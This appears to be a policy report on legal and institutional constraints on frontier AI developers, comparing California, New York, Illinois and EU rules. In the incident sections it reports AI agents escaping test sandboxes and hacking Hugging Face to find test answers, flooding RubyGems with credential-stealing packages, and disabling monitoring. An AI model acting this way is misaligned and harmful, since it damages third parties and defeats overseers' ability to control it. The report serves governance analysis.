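# Legal and Institutional Constraints on the Power of Private AI Developers

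## What power AI developers hold and what it takes to constrain it

Frontier AI developers are companies that train frontier models, the general-purpose AI systems at or near the limit of current capability. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. China has strong developers too. Shareholders and founders own the American companies, and no government runs them. Legislatures, presidents, courts, customers, employees and the companies themselves have all tried to limit what developers may do. Some of these limits are laws enforced by fines, and others are only signed public statements. Distinguishing strong limits from weak ones requires some understanding of what power the companies hold and what makes a limit work.

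### How a frontier model gets made and released

Training begins with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers have the network predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and code. After each batch, software adjusts the weights to make the predictions slightly better. This stage, called pretraining, can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Lawmakers often define a frontier model by the total computation used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), because a developer can estimate that figure before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

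Pretraining produces a model that predicts text well but is a poor assistant. In post-training, the company adjusts the weights further, using examples of good answers, ratings of the model's replies, and tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming problems. The company also applies its own rules about what the model should refuse at this stage. Staff then test the model for dangerous abilities, and managers decide whether to sell it. Usually the weights stay on servers that the company owns or rents, and customers pay for access, so the company can change or withdraw the model later. Some developers publish the weights instead. After that, anyone with enough hardware can run or modify the model, and nobody can recall it.

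*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which training environments to filter and which incidents to class as minor. A rule that applies only at release does not cover most of those decisions.

### Five kinds of power

An AI developer's most basic power is to decide what to build and when to release it. In September 2026 the heads of the largest developers said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI committed his company to the same step. Both commitments were voluntary. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no developer that had described who outside the company could stop anything. Anthropic also has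 a strong financial reason not to wait. Its share prospectus lists $518 billion in contracted future spending on infrastructure, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026).

Developers also decide what their models will and will not do for users. On 14 September Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct for its models. It bars them from resisting correction or shutdown, expanding their scope without authorisation, adopting goals nobody gave them, and hiding their reasoning from human auditors. Microsoft invited six weeks of public comment, but it controls the final wording. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that hundreds of millions of people use AI every day, so an edit to a document like this can reach more people than most national laws do.

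AI developers' economic power has grown very quickly. Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026) reports from company filings that Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.55 billion in the same months of 2025. Anthropic went public in November, with a single share held by its seven co-founders carrying 50.1% of the votes. Later that month, Parekh put Anthropic's market value at about $1.2 trillion and its annualized recent revenue at $81 billion, compared with a private valuation of $1.25 trillion and roughly $70 billion in annualized recent revenue for OpenAI. The revenue figures are only loosely comparable because Anthropic books the full value of some sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI books only its own share.

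Developers also know things about their AI systems that governments do not. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even with full access, engineers who noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May understood what it meant only after an audit in July. An outside regulator would have had little chance of working it out. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two further incidents that came to light more recently, one involving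 RubyGems in May and one involving an Australian government health portal in June.

Political influence is harder to measure. On 29 September 2026 six company leaders signed voluntary safety commitments, the White House Accord, with President Trump, so the companies it was meant to restrain were also parties to it. Companies also have influence without lobbying, because no government wants to be blamed for ending a large investment boom. Five technology companies (Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft) made capital investments worth 2.3% of US GDP over the first nine months of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). This influence has limits, and in November the Democrats won both houses of Congress in an election where many candidates ran against data centres. These examples don't establish whether such influence has steered regulation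 toward the industry's interest, which political scientists call regulatory capture.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) classifies power more abstractly, as economic, epistemic (over data and what counts as fact), narrative (over how people interpret the facts), authoritative (which rests on people accepting a right to command) or physical. By this classification, AI developers look strong in the first three kinds of power and weak in the last two, where the state still has the courts and the police.

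A bolder proposal is to treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, with each checking the others. A system would qualify, whether or not it is conscious, if others must arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and find it hard to bypass. One example given is a British welfare system that flagged around 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud, while the staff whom claimants could ask relied on the same opaque outputs. The case shows how responsibility can disappear. I think the idea of a fourth actor is less helpful as a guide to constraint, since a model has no bank account to fine and no officers to summon, so any duty still has to fall on the company that trained the model or the agency that used it.

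### What a constraint needs

A constraint on an AI developer needs four things: a rule clear enough that people can recognise a breach, information about whether the company complies, someone entitled to block the company's actions, and a sanction severe enough to deter it. Speed limits work because they have all four, in the form of posted numbers, roadside cameras, officers who can pull drivers over, and fines that most drivers would rather not pay. If any one is missing, the others lose most of their force.

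Rosenbacke and colleagues reach a similar list by starting from the person in charge. They define control to mean that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action, and are held accountable if they fail to. This takes authority, information, independence and accountability, all of which must operate while stopping can still change the outcome, so even a perfect inspection provides no control if it ends after the next model has shipped.

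They apply the definition to the evaluators whom Anthropic promised to admit. Anthropic cited bank supervision as its model, but a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay, follows known steps for escalating from a question to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator with a desk and a right to publish has no such independence, escalation process or powers. Regulators can also fail to use the powers they have. The Swiss regulator voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023.

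Under the proposed remedy, developers would first publish who holds each power, then sign contracts giving an outside supervisor the right to stop certain actions. Legislation would follow. The sequence has a precedent in the New York clearing house, which examined and expelled member banks before the United States had a central bank. The evidence for the plan consists of analogies to fifty older mechanisms. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, an interest they disclose.

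How much must a sanction hurt? The economist Gary Becker gave the standard answer in 1968. A company that weighs only money will comply when

*p* × *S* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that someone detects and punishes the breach, *S* is the size of the penalty, and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping a required safety test lets a developer release a model early and earn an extra $300 million. The regulator would catch this one time in ten, and the maximum fine is $10 million. The expected penalty is then $1 million, and the breach pays handsomely. At that detection rate the fine would have to exceed $3 billion. If inspectors and protected whistleblowers raised the chance of detection to 60%, a fine above $500 million would do.

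The real sums are of a similar size. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is about $185 million a day, so a $1 million fine equals roughly eight minutes of revenue. The fine would be larger relative to profit, and damage to the company's reputation or a personal threat to executives adds to *S*. But bigger fines cannot fix one problem with the formula, which is that some harms would exceed anything a company could pay. For those harms, a penalty afterwards is a poor substitute for someone who can stop the action beforehand.

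### Whether AI companies need special constraint

Every large company has some of these powers. The case for treating AI developers differently is that their product could replace the soldiers and officials whom people have needed to seize a state, and who can refuse to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). AI systems that do the same work might be openly loyal to one leader, have a secret loyalty that their makers trained into them, or give a small group exclusive use of abilities such as hacking and military planning. The heads of AI companies are among the people who could exploit this. The argument is about what future systems would make possible, and no such coup has taken place.

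In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei lists who might misuse AI to seize power, in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted the passage on companies as a warning about the next tier of risk, which is accurate, though Amodei ranks his own industry last of the four.

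His reasons are that the companies control data centres, know best how to use their models, and could use their products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base". He thinks ordinary corporate governance is "unlikely to be up to the task", since its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent fraud. A month later, Fortune (2026) reports, he told an interviewer that the concentration of power made him uncomfortable and had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident". An executive gains little by calling his own company a danger, which makes the warning somewhat more credible. But the ranking serves his interests, because it treats every government on it as a greater danger than AI companies.

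Amodei also concedes that companies lack a state's legitimacy, so much of what they would have to do to take over is already illegal. Two sceptics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, start from a similar position. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that governments should handle AI with the tools they use for other technologies. It rejects attempts to confine powerful AI to a few licensed developers, arguing that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and that licensing would reduce competition and leave many applications exposed to the same flaw in the same model. It favours resilience, meaning defences spread across society, along with more competition and several regulators instead of one.

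In May 2026 the pair refined this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider a measure more extraordinary, and in need of stronger justification, the more it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Their cautionary example is encryption. The US government restricted its export and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software, then backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

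Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread slowly through the economy fits poorly with the sales figures. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August. But the argument against licensing depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers and on freely available models trailing the best ones by only months, not on slow adoption. The bigger problem is that the argument mostly concerns keeping dangerous abilities away from outsiders. It gives much less guidance on a developer that abuses, or loses control of, a model it has not released. Narayanan and Kapoor do count concentration of power among the serious risks, and they support transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The two camps agree on those measures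 but disagree about whether anyone should be able to forbid a release.

A different objection is that the state is the greater danger. US law bars the government from wiretapping a phone without a warrant, as the former White House adviser Dean Ball noted in an interview with Persuasion. But Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation held in public, and AI could now transcribe and sort them all. *Locked Down*, by the policy writer Leicht, describes American officials tentatively considering limits on open models and moving control of AI policy toward the intelligence agencies. A constraint that gives the executive more control over models may therefore transfer power to the government without reducing it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring the executive to get Congress's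 approval before deploying AI in certain risky settings, on the ground that the executive's good faith is not enough. I would still constrain the companies, but I would ask of every measure who checks the official in charge.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) doubts that law can hold AI to account at all, because companies move between jurisdictions, governments are their customers, and autonomous systems fall outside categories such as intention and responsibility. The point about customers is a good one, but the point about mobility is weaker for frontier developers than for most software firms, because they depend on data centres that they cannot move abroad when a legislature passes a bill. Epoch AI estimates, as cited by Understanding AI, that more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States.

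### From law to social norm

The available constraints differ mainly in who can enforce them.

| Constraint | Who sets the rule | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | A legislature, or an agency it empowers | Regulators, prosecutors and sometimes injured people, through the courts | Fines, orders, damages, in some cases prison |
| Executive pressure | A president, minister or official | The same officials | Lost contracts, exclusion from government work |
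| Contract | The parties | The other party, through the courts | Damages, loss of the deal |
| Voluntary pledge | The company | Nobody directly | Embarrassment |
| Social norm | Staff, customers and peers | Anyone, informally | Resignations, lost business |

Law is slow to make, but it is the only one of the five constraints that both binds a company without its agreement and routinely lets the company contest the penalty before a judge. Executive pressure is fast and can be severe. Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a worrying case the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products. The official who applies such pressure can also drop it the next day for reasons unrelated to safety.

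A contract binds only those who sign it, and Rosenbacke and colleagues expect it to be least reliable when it is most needed, since a developer that stood to lose years of work by stopping could withdraw or move. Norms are unwritten, but people still act on them. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The categories also overlap. Breaking a mere pledge has few consequences, but a company that advertises a safety promise to customers and ignores it may face a claim for deception under ordinary consumer law.

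## Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

California has made safety promises of this kind legally binding. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, a document on how they assess and limit severe risks, and lets the state fine them for breaking it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year before signing it, he had vetoed a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. That bill would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" and made developers more clearly liable for harm, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts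 as further signs of a consensus on published frameworks.

### What SB 53 requires

The act applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. Reaching this threshold would take about 290 days with 10,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Only a handful of models have passed it, though Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A developer has heavier duties if it is a "large frontier developer", meaning that it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

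Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition does not cover discrimination, mass unemployment or bad medical advice.

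A large developer's first duty is to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must cover ten matters, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerously capable, what it does then, whether and how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

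Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. For smaller developers, the report contains little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders were involved. The developer does not have to show the report to the state before publishing it, and no official has to approve the release.

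Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow and covers four kinds of incident. The first two, theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they result in death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt, a developer might not have to report the theft of even the world's most capable model to California. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth, which requires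 no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test meant to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. The act also protects some employees who report dangers.

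Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the breach and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no fine if they don't.

California's act excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. A military agency and a developer could therefore agree to contract terms that exempt some uses of a model from the act.

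### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that made it less strict and brought it close to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation (previously $10 million) and $3 million for later ones (previously $30 million), according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They also replaced a computing test for large developers with California's revenue test.

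The two remaining differences from California's law are New York's 72-hour deadline for developers to disclose incidents and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rulemaking power could matter more than the deadline, because officials could use it to clarify duties without new legislation. The shorter deadline doesn't apply to incidents outside the law's definition. The definition's wording in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* closely follows California's, including the requirement that a loss of control kill or injure someone.

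Illinois passed SB 315 with almost no opposition, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which California and New York do not. The auditor's full report goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, while the public gets a redacted summary, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as a compliance audit. Such an auditor can establish whether a company kept the commitments in its framework, but has no mandate to judge whether those commitments were adequate.

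| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
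| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Annual |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Lawyers disagree about when some of the Illinois duties begin. National Law Review gives 2028 as the start date for the duties on frameworks, release reports and incident reporting, while the law firm Wilson Sonsini expects most provisions to apply from the start of 2027. This leaves it unclear whether developers must report incidents that occur in 2027.

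According to Mondaq, the three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which in practice means every major developer in the world. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a governance framework written to match all three laws.

### When the company writes its own standard

The idea behind these laws is "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, explains the reasoning. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. Developers have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. Legislators can then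 use what they learn to write better rules.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, reaches a similar view. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can, and credits the laws with holding developers to their safety commitments.

SB 53, however, relies more on trust than on verification. It creates no inspectors and requires no audits, and the state sees mostly summaries that the companies prepare. Each company writes its own safety rules, and the state can fine it for breaking those rules but not for writing weak ones. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs better ways to evaluate companies and fuller information on serious incidents. The companies and the state also draw much of their expertise from the same few institutions. Since working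 on the study, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

The act requires a developer to describe in its framework how it approaches outside assessment and dangerous capabilities, but sets no minimum standard for either. A developer could set its danger threshold so high that no foreseeable model would reach it, leaving the attorney general little to enforce. A competitor that promised rigorous tests would risk more fines because it would have more promises to break. Publication still provides some protection, since researchers, customers and journalists can compare the frameworks and embarrass the developer with the weakest one.

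The first public dispute over SB 53 concerned vague wording in OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework required safeguards for a model with this rating, to guard against it acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model.

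OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The company wrote the rule, decided what it meant when the model was released, and used imperfect tests to judge that it didn't apply to the model. That doesn't prove a breach. OpenAI said that its internal safety advisers had confirmed the judgment, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks. Adding one would give developers a reason to write them clearly.

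The case also shows some value in disclosure. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its account of the release.

Revising a commitment is even easier. A developer can drop one it finds inconvenient if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, even if the state finds the justification unconvincing. On a literal reading, a company could even loosen a rule, release a model and publish the change afterwards, though a court might hold it to the version on its website at the time. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points.

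### What a $1 million penalty amounts to

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17 hours' worth, for a company that makes $500 million a year. The same fine is about 0.001% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of roughly $81 billion. A fine of 0.2% of that revenue would be $162 million. New York's $3 million maximum for repeat violations equals around 23 minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and the $30 million maximum in the original RAISE Act would have equalled almost four hours.

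A developer can easily gain more from a breach than the maximum penalty. If a new model raised Anthropic's revenue by 5% (an invented figure), each day of earlier release would bring in about $9 million. Skipping a promised one-day test would then be profitable even if the state were certain to detect the breach and impose that penalty.

The total fine depends largely on what counts as one violation, which SB 53 does not define. If a court treated each day of a continuing breach as a separate violation, a year-long breach could cost $365 million. That is only about two days of Anthropic's revenue, but it would get the board's attention. A newly public company may also worry more about legal costs and a prosecutor's questions than about the fine.

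### The first year

Developers have published frameworks. Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, released its framework in December 2025 in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Incidents are harder to count because reports of them are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to send the legislature its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027.

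The most serious known incident of the year, the break-in at Hugging Face, fell outside the reporting rules because nobody was killed or injured, so it did not qualify as a reportable loss of control. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED, the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their isolated environment to the internet, then worked their way onto a machine with internet access. They targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

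KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text is less clear, because the exclusion applies to tests designed to elicit deception against the developer and this one was designed to measure hacking. A better candidate for a reportable incident emerged in October, when OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whether SB 53 covers that incident depends on whether the agents used deception and how much they raised the risk of catastrophe.

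Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on older laws. He opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 1 October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, and quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press mentions a claim under SB 53. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

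The older laws offer Bonta stronger remedies than SB 53, whose enforcement clause provides only for fines. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up its profits from the risky ones. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that he is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. It would take 400 of these to equal SB 53's maximum fine for a single breach, but a court order to secure every test environment could cost OpenAI far more than either penalty.

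### Attempts to close the gaps

In August, OpenAI, which had earlier lobbied against SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company proposed that developers monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but probably not another escape that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a model left its isolated environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

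Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could shield OpenAI from smaller rivals, but he also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Legislators could largely avoid the problem by applying the new duties only to developers above the $500 million revenue threshold.

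On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations that go further than OpenAI had asked. They would have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also widen incident reporting and let officials order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Another proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. These powers would need legislation. Newsom has already signed laws that create a system of outside verifiers and a registry of AI auditors, but as Jefferson Public Radio points out, neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or an auditor.

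### Whether the state can compel disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Opponents of disclosure laws can argue that a safety framework, unlike a list of ingredients, forces a company to give opinions on disputed risks in a form that the state prescribes. Two 2024 rulings by the federal appeals court that covers California support this argument. The court found that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. It also ruled against a California requirement that online businesses assess how their services might harm children.

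The reply rests on *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that lets governments require companies to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about their products and services, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. The date of an incident and the result of a safety test are facts of this kind. SB 53 also lets the developer largely decide the content of its framework, and incident reports go to an agency confidentially.

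The duty to summarise catastrophic-risk assessments is harder to defend because it resembles the requirement to assess harm to children, which the court rejected. The resemblance is closest for weapons, where the danger lies partly in what a model tells people, and weaker for cyberattacks that the model carries out itself. Newsom's proposals would raise fewer such problems, because an order to test a model or shut it down mainly regulates what a company does.

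## Binding rules in the European Union and China

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can already do much of what Newsom has only proposed. Under the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in all 27 member states, it can demand a developer's documents, test a model itself, seek the model's withdrawal and fine the company a share of its worldwide revenue. Chinese officials intervene earlier, since a company must satisfy them before it offers a chatbot to the public. Both systems give officials more power over developers than the American state laws do, but the limits on that power differ greatly between the two.

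### Duties for model providers

The AI Act divides developers, which it calls providers, into two tiers. The lower tier covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, these providers must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, and tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do. They must also adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and, if they have no base in the EU, appoint a representative there.

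The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning a potential for large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk once training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The 10,000 chips in the California example would pass it in 29 days. The Act has no revenue test, so a small company with a large model has the full set of duties. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is less capable than would be expected from the computation used to train it. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which will matter more as training becomes more efficient.

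Upper-tier providers have four extra duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect the model and its hardware from theft and misuse. Publishing the weights does not exempt them. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

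### When an incident counts as serious

OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in at Hugging Face, which fell outside California's reporting rules. The Institute for Law & AI explains that it is less clear whether the AI Act required OpenAI to do so. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote that definition for finished AI products and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, and the attack on Hugging Face did not damage any.

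The Commission tries to fix this by adding serious cybersecurity breaches in its guidelines, though these do not bind courts. One example is a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, which suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers incidents involving unreleased models. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, during the incident. Since the definition includes indirect causes, Sol's involvement could bring the whole incident under the Act.

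An attack by internal models alone would be a harder case. The Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include using a model for internal work that is essential to a product sold to others, though no court has ruled on this interpretation. Under it, an unreleased model that writes much of a developer's commercial software might count as placed on the market.

In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of shared code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident. The Institute for Law & AI suggests being more lenient with companies that report everything, as aviation regulators are. That would help with companies that are reluctant to report, but it would do little when a company has not yet understood an incident, as OpenAI had not in May.

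### The Code of Practice

The Act states its duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted the Code after consulting companies and others, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, or else they must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

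Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and generally gives the AI Office a report on each model's risks before the model's release. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. As in California, the company decides how much risk is acceptable, but in the EU the AI Office can disagree and use its legal powers.

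Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter in 2025, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer.

Signing the Code affects how closely the Commission looks at a company. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) points out that the Commission's guidelines promise signatories "increased trust" and tell other companies to expect more requests for information. The Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. But signing gives no immunity, and the two companies under the most public scrutiny so far, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed the entire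 Code.

The Code may also matter in a dispute over outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. The Act's list of duties includes evaluation and adversarial testing but does not mention outside experts. The requirement to use them comes from the Code, which allows exceptions. A company like Meta could therefore argue that its own staff may do all the testing.

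### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now has four main powers.

| Power | What the Commission can seek | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information, Article 91 | Documents and anything else it needs to judge compliance | Several rounds of requests since August |
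| Evaluation, Article 92 | Access to the model for its own tests | None |
| Measures, Article 93 | Compliance, lower risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | None |
| Fines, Article 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

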